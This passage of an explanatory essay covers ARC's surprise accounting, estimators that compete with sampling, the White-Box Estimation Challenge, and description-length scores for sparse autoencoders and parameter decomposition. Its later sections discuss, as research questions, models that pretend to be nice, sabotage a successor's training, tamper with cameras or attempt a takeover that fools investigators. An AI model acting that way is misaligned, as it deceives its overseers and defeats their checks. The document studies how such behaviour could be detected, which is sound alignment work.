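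ARC's initial version of the principle had no context c, so π could simply contain the correct average for the estimator to copy. For the 432-parameter network, π would just be "95.3%". Random contexts prevent this because the writer of π doesn't know which question the estimator will have to answer. For example, the context could be the first five numbers, and the question could be how often the network is right over all possible values of the last five. If a context has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ different questions, and no explanation about as long as the weights can hold all the answers, so the estimator has to work out the answer from the structure of the network. Averaging over noisy copies of the network has a similar effect, because a memorised 95.3% would be wrong for nearly all of them.

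The principle requires the error to be small only on average over contexts. ARC's reason is that some networks could interpret c as a computer program and run it. An explanation that was accurate in every context would then have to predict the output of any program, despite being written before the program was known.

Under surprise accounting, writing the answer into an explanation doesn't improve its score, because the answer's surprise is counted. Squared error has no such penalty, so ARC had to design the question to prevent answers from simply being written down.

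### A circuit that outputs 1 only 49% of the time

Some facts about a network have no explanation, and ARC uses a Boolean circuit with 100 input bits to show how an estimator should handle them. A simple estimate that assumes independence is that the circuit outputs 1 for half of its inputs, but the true share is 49%. If the outputs were unrelated, a gap this large across 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs couldn't be chance, so something must explain it. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the gap, since their average typically misses the true share by half a percentage point.

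The cause could be that several gates share inputs. If an explanation includes this fact, the estimator can correct its figure without running the circuit.

The output might instead depend only on the first 10 bits. Those have 1,024 combinations, and a circuit that behaves randomly on them would output 1 for about 512, give or take 16. This circuit outputs 1 for 502, which is within that range. The explanation should therefore include the fact that only the first 10 bits matter and leave out the 49%, which is an accident. The estimator finds the 49% by checking all 1,024 combinations.

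The circuit also shows how surprise accounting treats such an accident. The chance of getting exactly 502 is about 2%, or 5.6 bits of surprise (a calculation that isn't in ARC's post). Those bits count toward the surprise of the explanation if it includes the number, and toward the residual surprise otherwise. The total is the same either way, so explaining the accident doesn't improve the score.

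An estimator limited to 512 runs should check 512 of the combinations and count the rest as even odds. Its expected squared error is then a quarter of what 512 random samples would give. ARC considers such gains modest, and it expects that for many networks there is a range of budgets in which even the best mechanistic estimate beats sampling only slightly. It therefore asks only that an estimator match sampling in every case. It hopes that an estimator that can do this would beat sampling by a wide margin on trained networks, which have far more structure to exploit.

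### Why ARC changed its emphasis

Until 2025, ARC looked for conditions that any good explanation should satisfy, and surprise accounting was one result. In *Low probability estimation*, an October talk, Hilton (2025) said that ARC had made some progress with bits of surprise but always found it "very confusing" to establish why a particular condition was necessary. He found the comparison with sampling clearer because it defines an explanation by what one can do with it.

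The new goal also made it easier to tell whether a method had succeeded. *Competing with sampling* describes 2025 as the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) year of fastest progress since at least 2022 and attributes most of that progress to the new goal. ARC started with a problem that has no trained weights. Given k random directions in space, the task is to estimate how likely another random direction is to lie within 90 degrees of all of them. ARC's algorithm adds one direction at a time and keeps a polynomial that approximates the result so far. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes general methods of this kind that compete with sampling, including on random logic formulas and the permanents of random matrices.

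ARC then applied cumulant propagation, which extends covariance propagation to groups of three or more quantities, to networks with several layers and random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of layers and a suitably small tolerance, the time needed for a given accuracy is lower than with sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports tests on networks with 4 hidden layers of 256 neurons. The best algorithms beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the operations for the same error. They often took longer to run, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise the code. ARC says it discovered the details that made this work only because it had changed its goal.

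These results don't cover the 432-parameter network for three reasons. The guarantee applies only to networks that are wide enough, and this one has width 16. The network also uses the same weights at every step, which allows more intricate structure to arise than fresh weights in each layer would. ARC expects random recurrent networks to be much harder for this reason, and thinks an algorithm for them might be a major step towards the full principle. Finally, the network is trained. A bell curve with a few low-order corrections describes the activations of a random network well, but in a trained network particular higher-order corrections can become important, and the estimator would need advice about which ones to track.

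The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) says that good estimates for trained networks are hard to design "even for tiny models". ARC therefore used only random networks when it launched the contest with AIcrowd, a competition host. Entrants estimate a network's average outputs within a fixed budget of operations, and the lowest squared error wins. They may use any method, and ARC encourages them to use language models, since a well-defined score lets a machine search for improvements.

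Random networks were already difficult. In the first phase, the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the budget was enough to run a network roughly 65,000 times, counting one multiplication and one addition per weight. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make cumulant methods more competitive. The second phase accepts entries until 17 October 2026.

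A contestant who writes as jamesrahenry measured the depth at which sampling overtakes the formulas. It was about 24 layers for networks with 64 neurons per layer, and more than 48 for networks with 1,024. The network shape used in the first phase was almost exactly on this boundary.

### What each score rewards

Surprise accounting doesn't count the computation an explanation requires, because deduction adds no bits, whereas squared error ignores the explanation's length in bits provided that it isn't much longer than the weights. Nobody selected a random network, so it embodies no bits of optimization, and an empty explanation is enough under surprise accounting. Yet ARC needed new mathematics to estimate the average output of such a network with less computation than sampling.

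Squared error is much easier to calculate than a total in bits. It takes an estimate, a count of operations, and a reference value from a very large number of samples. A total in bits requires choosing a reference class, judging the probability of each fact the explanation relies on, counting no fact twice, and finding out how many bits of optimization went into the network.

But squared error can reward an estimate that explains nothing. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that for a very rare event, an estimated probability of zero is already extremely accurate. If the true probability is one in a billion, that estimate has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸, while 100,000 samples have an expected squared error of 10⁻¹⁴, which is 10,000 times larger. Under surprise accounting, the estimate would incur infinite surprise if the event ever occurred.

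According to jamesrahenry, two teams in the contest independently found that multiplying the formulas' answer by about 0.992 improved it threefold, and nobody could derive the number. An unexplained constant like this would add to an explanation's surprise in bits, but a score based on squared error counts only the improvement. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offers a separate prize, at its own discretion, for the method that most improves understanding. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say that ARC is less interested in methods that depend heavily on sampling, fine-tuned constants or opaque code written by language models.

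Counting operations has loopholes too. One contestant found and reported that the official counter left out the additions in one kind of operation, which roughly doubled the budget. In the second phase, AIcrowd banned all computing that its counter can't measure. Moving information from an explanation into its estimator causes a similar problem, but the organisers could settle theirs by writing rules for the counter. Nobody has found comparable rules for choosing a reference class.

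ARC still defines full understanding by surprise accounting, but it now focuses on matching sampling, which it considers easier and more relevant to estimating the probability of rare events. It has achieved neither goal for the 432-parameter network.

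## Language models: description length for features and for weights

Nobody has computed the total surprise of a network with 432 weights, and even a small language model has millions. Researchers have still scored parts of language models in bits. These scores use the same two-part idea as surprise accounting, but they measure how briefly someone can describe a network's activations or the weights it uses on each input.

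### A dictionary of features as a code

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer turns every token into a list of activations. In the small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the list has 768 numbers, and most of them mean little on their own. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list using a much larger dictionary of features. Its encoder gives every feature a strength, which is 0 for nearly all of them. Its decoder stores a list of 768 numbers for each feature and adds up the lists of the active features, each multiplied by the feature's strength. Training pushes this sum towards the original activations while keeping the number of active features low.

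Researchers want features that people can understand, but they can't easily train on human ratings, so they reward sparsity instead. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed description length as a better target. They imagine sending the activations to a friend, who may receive them with a small error. The sender transmits the strengths for each token and, once, the decoder that turns strengths back into activations. If L₀ features are active out of D, and each strength needs B bits, then

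bits per token ≤ L₀ × (B + log₂ D), approximately

because the sender has to name each active feature and give its strength. The decoder's own bits don't grow with the amount of text, so the formula omits them.

The authors also require independent additivity, meaning that someone can understand each feature without knowing which others are active. With 25,000 features there are over 300 million pairs, far too many for anyone to check for interactions.

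For GPT-2 they compared an existing autoencoder with two extremes, using 7 bits per strength.

| Description of the activations | Active features | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The 768 activations themselves | 768 | None | 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The formula gives the last figure as 7 + 1,999. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993, which is 7 × 1,999 and seems to be a mistake. The autoencoder has the shortest description with either figure.

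They acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the autoencoder reproduces only 93% of the variance in the activations and the other two descriptions are exact. Their method finds the shortest description within a set error limit, while surprise accounting would also count the bits needed to correct the error. The rough calculation that follows isn't in the paper, and it assumes that the missing 7% is spread evenly over the 768 numbers and that the errors follow a bell curve. Knowing the autoencoder's version then saves ½ log₂(1/0.07) = 1.92 bits on each number, or 1,473 bits per token, but the strengths take up to 1,405 bits. Describing the activations exactly would therefore save only about 68 bits out of 5,376, although a more efficient code for the strengths would save more.

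### How large the dictionary should be

A larger dictionary usually allows fewer active features for the same error. Minimising only the number of active features therefore favours enlarging the dictionary until it is a lookup table with one entry for every example. Description length counteracts this because identifying an active feature in a dictionary of D entries takes log₂ D bits, which increases with D.

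Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by training autoencoders of many sizes to the same error on unseen images. Narrow dictionaries with many active features learned point-like fragments, and the widest ones learned features that looked like whole digits from the training set. Dictionaries of intermediate width gave the shortest descriptions, and their features resembled pen strokes that several digits share. This is encouraging, but the autoencoders described images, not a network's activations.

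In the GPT-2 example, the term log₂ D only weakly penalises a larger dictionary. Doubling the dictionary to 50,000 features adds 1 bit for each active feature, so the description becomes shorter once the number of active features falls from 65 to 62. The formula also doesn't penalise a lookup table for a finite collection of text. A table with an entry for each of a billion tokens would take only 30 + 7 = 37 bits per token, far fewer than 1,405. The paper's extreme case has a long description because it has an entry for every possible text. The smaller table is a bad description because its decoder would have to store a billion lists of 768 numbers, but the formula omits the decoder. In the MNIST experiment, the requirement of a low error on new images probably made up for this omission, since memorised digits match other people's handwriting poorly.

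Omitting the decoder's description length is harmless for the ordinary autoencoder. The decoder has 19.2 million numbers, which take 134 million bits at 7 bits each. The autoencoder saves 3,971 bits per token over the raw activations, so the total saving exceeds the decoder's length after about 34,000 tokens. If the error is also counted, the saving is only 68 bits per token, and this takes about two million tokens.

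Description length also gives a rule for feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Suppose two yes-or-no properties, A and B, each apply to 10% of tokens. The dictionary can have one feature for each property, or three features for "only A", "only B" and "both". With three features, fewer are active on average, so sparsity always favours the split. Description length, calculated here from the formulas of Ayonrinde and colleagues, favours the split only if A and B occur together often enough.

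| Tokens with both A and B | Bits with two features | Bits with three features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (unrelated) | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 3% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| 8% | 0.938 | 0.685 |

### Splitting the weights

A dictionary of features describes a network's activations but does not explain how the weights compute one set of activations from the previous one. Parameter decomposition is meant to explain this by writing the weights as a sum of parts, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input.

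Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, derived their method from MDL. They want the parts to add up to the original weights, they want the network to use few of them on each input, and they want each part to be simple. They measure simplicity by rank. A matrix of rank 1 reads the activations along a single direction and writes along a single direction, and the rank of any other matrix is the smallest number of such pieces that add up to it. With C parts in all, the description of one input x takes

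bits for x = sum, over the parts used on x, of (log₂ C + α × rank)

The first term is the number of bits needed to identify the part, and α is the number needed to state how strongly each rank-1 piece acts. With illustrative values of C = 1,024 and α = 8, two rank-1 pieces that the network always uses together take 2 × (10 + 8) = 36 bits as separate parts and 10 + 16 = 26 bits as one, so minimizing description length merges them. But the researchers set α by hand, and at α = 0 all the parts merge into one, which is the original network.

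One error term is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts. Another measures how much the output changes when the network runs with only the parts it is supposed to need. The error is not measured in bits. Gradient methods cannot minimise a rank or a count directly, so Braun and colleagues trained on smooth substitutes and added the terms together with adjustable coefficients.

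The researchers tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One stores 40 features in 10 dimensions, and the parts the method found point almost exactly along the true directions (cosine similarity 0.996) but are about 6% too short. Another computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so no neuron belongs to a single function, but the method still found a separate part for each function. The method needed a lot of computation and was so sensitive to its settings that, for one hand-built network, the researchers reported a result picked from many runs.

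In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) removed the shortening, made the method more stable and reduced the compute it needs, though they still tested it mostly on toy networks. They trained a helper network to predict which parts each input needs, and tested its predictions by removing random amounts of the other parts.

### A language model with 67 million weights

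*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest version, the first applied to a whole language model. The model has four layers and 67 million weights, and the researchers trained it on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They split the 28 million weights outside its vocabulary tables into rank-1 parts. Of the 38,912 parts they allowed, about 10,000 were used, and the model needs 205 of them per token on average.

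The main change is that an adversary now chooses how much to remove of each part that a token supposedly doesn't need, so as to do the most damage. This guards against a kind of cheating that Bushnaq and colleagues describe. For each text, someone could invent a part that reproduces the network's output on that text alone, then add one final part containing whatever is needed to make the parts add up correctly. Each text would need only one part and the output would be perfect, but the parts would be a lookup table of the training data, unrelated to how the network works. The table fails the new test because switching on the parts for other texts ruins the output.

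This limits dictionary growth in parameter decomposition more firmly than the term log₂ D does. When the researchers allowed between half and four times as many parts as in the main run, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the figure above). They compared this with transcoders, sparse dictionaries that imitate a whole layer instead of describing its activations. In the smaller transcoder dictionary, 57% of the features had more than one match in a dictionary eight times as large, compared with 2.7% for the parts.

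The table gives the model's loss, the average surprise of the next token in real text. The figures are presumably in nats, the usual unit in machine learning (one nat is 1.44 bits). The last column shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| What runs | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
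| Needed parts only | 2.94 | 12% |

The needed parts alone have a loss of 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original model. That model reached 2.94 after an eighth of its training, so the needed parts alone lose much of what it learned later.

The adversary does far more damage. After 20 steps of searching for the worst removals, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original's output (the extra surprise from using the wrong probabilities) is 0.83. After 320 steps it is 40, much worse than giving equal odds to all 50,277 tokens, which could never score above 10.8. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they argue against requiring full robustness because the unneeded parts each add a little noise that mostly cancels, and an adversary can remove exactly the parts that were doing the cancelling. Unstructured noise caused the same difficulty in the proofs about the network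 that finds the largest of four numbers. Nobody yet knows how much robustness is enough.

### What the bits leave out

By the formula above, naming the 205 parts for one token takes 205 × log₂ 9,972, or about 2,700 bits, before counting how strongly they act. The next token carries at most log₂ 50,277 = 15.6 bits, so making it less surprising can't offset the 2,700. We had the same problem with the arithmetic circuit when we counted the information an explanation gives about the inner wires on every input. Surprise accounting doesn't count these bits, because anyone who has the weights and the text can deduce which parts are active, and deduction adds no bits.

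Surprise accounting would count the parts, which the scores for parameter decomposition omit. Bushnaq and colleagues leave them out on the ground that they are described only once, so their length is negligible given enough text. Each part consists of a reading list and a writing list, which together have 1,536 or 3,840 numbers depending on the matrix. The parts in use therefore contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million weights in the original matrices. The decomposition doesn't shorten the description of the network as a whole. The parts also leave a remainder, the small difference between the weights and the sum of the parts.

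The helper network that decides which parts are needed is larger still, with about 540 million weights based on its published dimensions, eight times as many as the language model. Whether these weights should count is debatable, since in principle one could find which parts matter by removing them one at a time. But the figure of 205 parts per token depends on the helper's choices, so someone who received the parts without the helper would not know which 205 to look at.

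Bushnaq and colleagues consider how precisely someone must write down each part. The more often the network uses a part, the more digits it needs, because any rounding error recurs on every token that uses the part. If the damage grows with the square of the rounding error, as it normally does around a good fit, each number needs about ½ log₂ n bits for n uses, plus a constant. This is the same length that a fitted parameter has under MDL. Bushnaq and colleagues used this argument to motivate a training penalty, not to compute a total description length.

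| Score | What it encodes | Error | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length of features | Active features and their strengths on each token | Squared distance from the activations, kept below a limit | The decoder, and how the network uses the activations |
| Description length of weights | Parts that the network needs on each input | Changes in weights and outputs, added with adjustable weights | The parts, the remainder and the helper network |
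| Surprise accounting | Facts about the network that one behaviour relies on | Surprise of that behaviour in bits, added to the total | Computation |

### When the scores could agree

A dictionary of features has to describe every variation in the activations, including those that never affect the output. For the Boolean circuit, a regularity in the wiring belonged in the explanation only if it made the output less surprising, and the autoencoder's squared error doesn't make that distinction. Parameter decomposition is closer to surprise accounting because it tests the effect on the output, and because weights stay the same across inputs, so their bits could be counted once. But it has to work with the network's actual weights, so it could not replace ARC's circuit with "x₁ OR (NOT x₁)".

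The two would nearly agree if someone picked one behaviour, listed only the parts it needs, counted the contents of those parts once, and added the surprise of the outputs in bits. One of the case studies allows a rough attempt. After an opening angle bracket, a "u", a comma and a "v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. A set of 14 parts is enough to predict the bracket when all other parts are off. Picking 14 parts out of 9,972 takes about 150 bits. An explanation that raised the bracket's probability from one in 50,277 to 0.547 would save 14.7 bits per text, so if the same parts served every closing bracket, the savings would exceed the bits needed to name the parts after 11 texts. The parts contain at least 21,500 numbers, and even at 1 bit per number, the savings would take about 1,500 texts to exceed the total. Surprise accounting might need far fewer bits,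 since it counts only the facts about those numbers that the behaviour relies on, but nobody has identified those facts.

Those 14 parts also fail completely when the adversary can switch on other parts. For a similar prompt that stops after the "u", a set that withstands the adversary has 162 parts. Under the presumption of independence, ARC might accept the shorter list, whereas a proof would need the longer one.

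The Alignment Research Center now takes an explanation of a model to be a mechanistic estimate of its loss, whereas the losses in the table above came from running the model on sampled text. Bushnaq and colleagues draw diagrams of how a model's parts influence one another, but they say that nobody can compute an output from these diagrams without the model. They also call the description length of the weights "merely a proxy" for that of the computation.

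### Are short and accurate explanations good ones?

Transcoders can give a sparse and accurate description that still misleads. Bushnaq and colleagues trained some to replace all four MLP layers at once, each receiving the output of the ones before it. The best of them raised the model's loss by only 0.32. When each transcoder instead received the original model's activations, which should be easier, the loss rose by 1.6 to 2.2. The researchers concluded that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors, which the original layers never had to do.

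Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that explanations have other virtues besides fitting the facts briefly. They take their criteria from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science. Bayesian accounts judge an explanation by its prior probability and by how probable it makes the evidence. Thomas Kuhn's list of virtues includes breadth of scope and fruitfulness for further research. David Deutsch says an explanation should be hard to vary, so that changing its details would spoil it. Nomological accounts are based on general laws. By these standards, current interpretability methods often neglect four virtues: simplicity, unification (bringing separate facts under one account), co-explanation (accounting for several observations together) and an appeal to general principles. Description length helps with simplicity, but the other three concern how an explanation relates to facts beyond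 the one it was built for, and a score for a single behaviour doesn't obviously measure them.

A defender of surprise accounting could answer that bits already measure part of this. Suppose two behaviours each have a separate 30-bit explanation, and one 40-bit mechanism explains both. The separate explanations score better when each behaviour is scored alone, but scoring both together rewards unification, because the shared mechanism takes 40 bits instead of 60. An explanation that is easy to vary has many free choices, and each of them adds bits. General laws could enter through the reference class, since someone who already knows that networks for modular addition tend to place numbers on circles would find the circles in the next such network less surprising. This last answer is the weakest, because a reference class can also include the fact that needs explaining.

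Part of the critique assumes that explanations are for people, but ARC writes its explanations for an estimator to use, and it expects most of the structure in neural networks to be too complex for anyone to understand fully. On this view, people don't need to be able to understand the parts separately, and independent additivity is unnecessary.

Fruitfulness is harder to express in bits. Bushnaq and colleagues found a part of a language model that acts on the first character of emoticons, and they changed its output so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face. The edit needed no training data, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects, and the researchers acknowledge that they chose the task because its parts were unusually easy to isolate. Still, they could make the edit only because they knew which part to change, and another explanation with the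 same total surprise might not identify that part.

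## Language models: rare behaviour, real-world data and the search for explanations

Applying ARC's sum to a large language model starts with choosing a behaviour to explain. For safety, the natural choice is that the model never does some particular bad thing, such as sabotaging the training of its successor. Researchers can check that a Boolean circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 inputs, but they can't check a language model on every text. Testing can show at most that the model did nothing bad in, say, a million random trials.

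### One bad output in a million

If a model gives a million answers and one is catastrophic, an explanation can treat the bad answer as noise by giving every answer a one-in-a-million chance of being bad. The bad answer then carries log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.9 bits of surprise and the other 999,999 together carry 1.4 bits, for a total of about 21 bits. This total and the others in this part are simple arithmetic and don't come from ARC.

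An explanation of what triggers the bad answer can remove at most those 21 bits. If it relies on more than 21 bits of facts about the weights, it raises the total, and a search for the lowest total will leave it out. A million tokens of ordinary text carry about 3.9 million bits for the 67-million-weight model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Predicting that text better by 0.00002 bits per token would remove about as many bits as a perfect explanation of the bad answer.

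More testing helps, but slowly. The last column assumes that an account of the trigger takes 10,000 bits and predicts every bad output exactly.

| Share of outputs that are bad | Bits per million outputs, treated as noise | Outputs needed before the account pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 11,400 | 880,000 |
| 1 in a million | 21 | 470 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.03 | 320 billion |

A behaviour that never appears in the sample adds no surprise for an explanation to reduce. If the true rate of bad answers is one in a million, a sample of a million answers has a 37% chance of containing none. In that case, the claim that the model never misbehaves leaves no residual surprise, while the correct rate leaves 1.4 bits, so the true claim scores slightly worse.

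When a reader asked how surprise accounting would work in such cases, Hilton gave two answers. One was to explain the sampled bound and then extend the explanation. A tester finds that the model does the bad thing less than once in a million trials, looks for the best explanation of that fact, and uses it to work out how likely the bad thing is. Hilton's example was the Boolean circuit. Someone who knew only that it outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs would probably still settle on the De Morgan pattern, which shows that it does so on all of them. The bit counts support this. The claim that at most 2 of the 256 outputs are FALSE has 241 bits of surprise without an explanation. The total is 95 bits with the final OR gate, 96 with the pattern of NOT gates added, and still 23 with the full pattern.

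This works because the same gates produce every output. A language model, however, could behave well nearly always for one reason and badly on rare occasions for another. Missing the second reason barely changes an explanation's score, so whether the explanation includes it depends on the estimator. Suppose the bad output requires 40 apparently unrelated conditions, each with a probability of one half. An estimator that works through the relevant weights gives the bad output a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, and this deduction adds no bits. An estimator that skips those weights gives it a probability of zero. Over a million harmless answers, the two totals differ by about a millionth of a bit.

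Hilton's other answer resembles fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further for a narrower purpose. Researchers would first minimize the total surprise of the model's average loss, which should produce a rich explanation because nearly everything the model has learned affects the loss. They would then adjust the explanation with an objective that concentrates on rare cases. Explaining the rare behaviour would then take only the bits that the explanation doesn't already contain. If the explanation already covers 1,000 situations that the model recognises, and the model misbehaves in one of them, naming it takes 10 bits, which is less than 21. If the misbehaviour depends on 10,000 bits of machinery that nothing else uses, the adjustment has to come from the new objective, because describing that machinery would still increase total surprise. Hilton said that ARC was considering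 objectives other than surprise accounting for events too rare to sample.

ARC's first empirical paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs*, estimated how likely a transformer is to choose a particular, very improbable token next. Hilton reported that methods using the network's internals beat naive sampling, after which the team moved to simpler networks with random weights. ARC also gives a small example of how using structure can reduce the number of samples needed. A detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Estimating the three chances separately takes about 3 million samples, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the detector's verdict directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

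An estimator could also be used to assess a single case. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) described how one might ask for the probability that an investigation of a particular incident would find something horribly wrong. This probability should jump when a model starts to attempt a takeover, though the estimator would never output a claim that the model was "trying" to do anything. He acknowledged that the question fails if the takeover would also fool the investigators.

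### Facts that aren't in the weights

A language model predicts text well partly because of how the world is. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of the 2008 election and everything that led up to it, none of which is inside the network. An explanation of GPT-2 therefore has to take the pairing as a brute fact, which ARC calls an empirical regularity. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi argued that ARC was most likely to fail at handling this dependence on the world. He had worked there from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become sceptical of the plan.

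Surprise accounting can handle this example. Naming two tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 takes 31.2 bits, and each "Obama" that becomes predictable saves up to 15.6 bits, so including the fact can lower the total surprise from the third occurrence onwards. But someone could also declare it a brute fact that the model behaves nicely whenever it is prompted to. That would not explain what ARC wants to understand, because a model that only pretends to be nice produces the same regularity.

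When Matolcsi was at ARC, the plan was to avoid drawing a line between the two. A loss function would measure how much each thing mattered, and a search with a fixed computing budget would explain the important and easy things first. He thought nobody knew how to write such a loss function. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but doesn't know that gravity connects these facts. A score that rewards unification, as total surprise does, would lead the search to rediscover Newton's theory. The search could then use more computing than training did and still never reach the deception.

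ARC usually answered that an explanation needs to contain only as much knowledge as the model has. Matolcsi couldn't see how to make that precise, especially for a tiny network that finds the second-largest number, which doesn't know anything in the ordinary sense.

He raised a related problem about models that use tools. If a model solves problems by running Python code, an explanation of its success has to include the fact that the Python interpreter works, and the weights don't contain the interpreter. Explanations in terms of goals are more dangerous. "The system is competent, and its goal is to make the cameras show a diamond in the vault" is a short explanation of why the cameras show a diamond, but it fits equally well whether the system guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

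One defence in the comments was that the same choice arises when gradient descent trains a model. The model has too few parameters to memorise every falling fruit separately, yet it learns which facts to store and which to derive. On this view, a loss function for explanations would only have to treat as brute facts what training does, and "this model deceives people" would not be among them. Matolcsi replied that he wasn't surprised that training finds a compact model of the world. But deception may neither improve the model's performance nor make anything simpler, so he saw no reason why an objective built on the same preferences would favour explaining it.

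Hilton agreed that the programme was daunting and at first preferred to leave real data until ARC had a working notion of explanation. After further discussion he conceded that no realistic application to alignment can avoid real data. Another suggestion was to define the inputs with a generative network that turns random numbers into text, which would make the whole question mathematical. But that network has to be trained on real text, so it would contain the same facts.

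### ARC's 2026 answer: sample the world, deduce the model

In 2026 a researcher who had just returned to ARC, apparently Christiano, replied to Matolcsi's post. He wrote that in 2025 ARC still expected to treat some logical facts as brute, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. That was alarming, because a model's honesty might then count as a brute fact too. ARC now aims to explain everything that is purely computational. An estimator should be able to deduce how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen, and to do so more accurately than someone who plays out many games. The only regularities left to learn would be facts about inputs from an unknown source.

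This also removes the need to decide what to explain. ARC wants one explanation of the whole network, about as large as the network, and would leave the endless unstructured detail to the estimator, which resolves more of it the longer it runs. A mechanism behind a one-in-a-million behaviour would belong in the explanation because training had put it into the weights, even if the behaviour adds very few bits to a sample.

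Among the brute facts that remain, the reply proposes preferring simple ones, such as "Obama follows Barack". "The model M always behaves nicely", treated as a fact about the data, amounts to the hypothesis that something draws texts at random and throws away those on which M isn't nice. Stating that hypothesis requires describing M. Even at one bit per parameter, describing a model with a trillion parameters would take a trillion bits, compared with 31 for "Obama".

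This is a good answer to the example, and it has the same form as MDL. But it shifts most of the difficulty to other problems, as noted in the reply. It requires a complete account of a network's learned structure, which ARC can't yet give for a network with 432 weights. Someone also has to choose which facts about the world to model, so the question of how much to explain arises again for the data. ARC proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, because this should cover everything the model could have learned. Matolcsi answered that he was no longer close enough to the work to argue the point.

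In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer explains why data and models should be treated differently. Researchers can't deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice, so they have to count. Counting is safe because, unless somebody has deliberately poisoned the data, nothing has optimized it to mislead an observer. But gradient descent has heavily optimized a model's weights to look good to its developers, and possibly to fool them, so researchers can't assume that the model's unseen behaviour resembles its tested behaviour.

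Winer illustrates the division of labour with inputs that follow a bell curve of known width and unknown centre. T samples are used to estimate the centre, and a function's average is then deduced from the estimated curve. The error shrinks at the same rate as with ordinary sampling, but it is smaller for the same number of samples. The gain can be large for rare events. Suppose the curve has standard deviation 1, its true centre is 0, and the function signals an alarm when the input exceeds 3, which happens about once in 740 times. For large T, counting alarms has an expected squared error of 0.00135/T, while deducing the rate from the estimated centre has an error of 0.00002/T, so counting needs about 69 times as many samples. (These figures are a separate calculation, not Winer's.) The gain depends on the tail of the real distribution having the assumed shape. ARC has spent little time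 on real data so far, and Winer describes the problem as a list of technical questions that nobody there has got round to.

### Building the explanation during training

Even if a short explanation of a finished model exists, there may be no practical way to find it. For example, someone who watches two 1,024-bit primes being multiplied knows the factors, but there is no known feasible way to recover them from the product alone. Writing the factors down takes just 2,048 bits. Scored in bits, they are an excellent explanation of the product, but the score doesn't help anyone find them.

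Winer fears that neural networks could be like this in general. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This would scramble a program so that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If training could hide an algorithm in the weights this thoroughly, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore wants to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it forms. The estimator would learn whatever the model learns, including scientific facts that no human knows, so a harmful plan that relies on such a fact would still raise its estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

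ARC calls the formal version "train and explain". It adds a requirement to the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can do at least as well as sampling. A training algorithm T takes a string of random bits, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, and returns the trained weights. For every T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that takes the same random bits and returns an explanation in at most a constant multiple of T's running time. The estimator's error then has to match sampling error on average over the random bits. If explaining a model took as long as training it, developers would pay twice as much for computing, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

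Matolcsi asked what would happen if ARC finished its method while a company was still building on a base model from 2024, whose training nobody had monitored. He believed that ARC accepted this could be fatal unless the company agreed to train a new model from scratch, which it may not want to do. He also found it daunting that the explanation would have to start during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and be general enough to explain any later behaviour after small changes.

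Christiano describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. Matolcsi is less sure. The case that worries him most is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple argument for it and couldn't find one.

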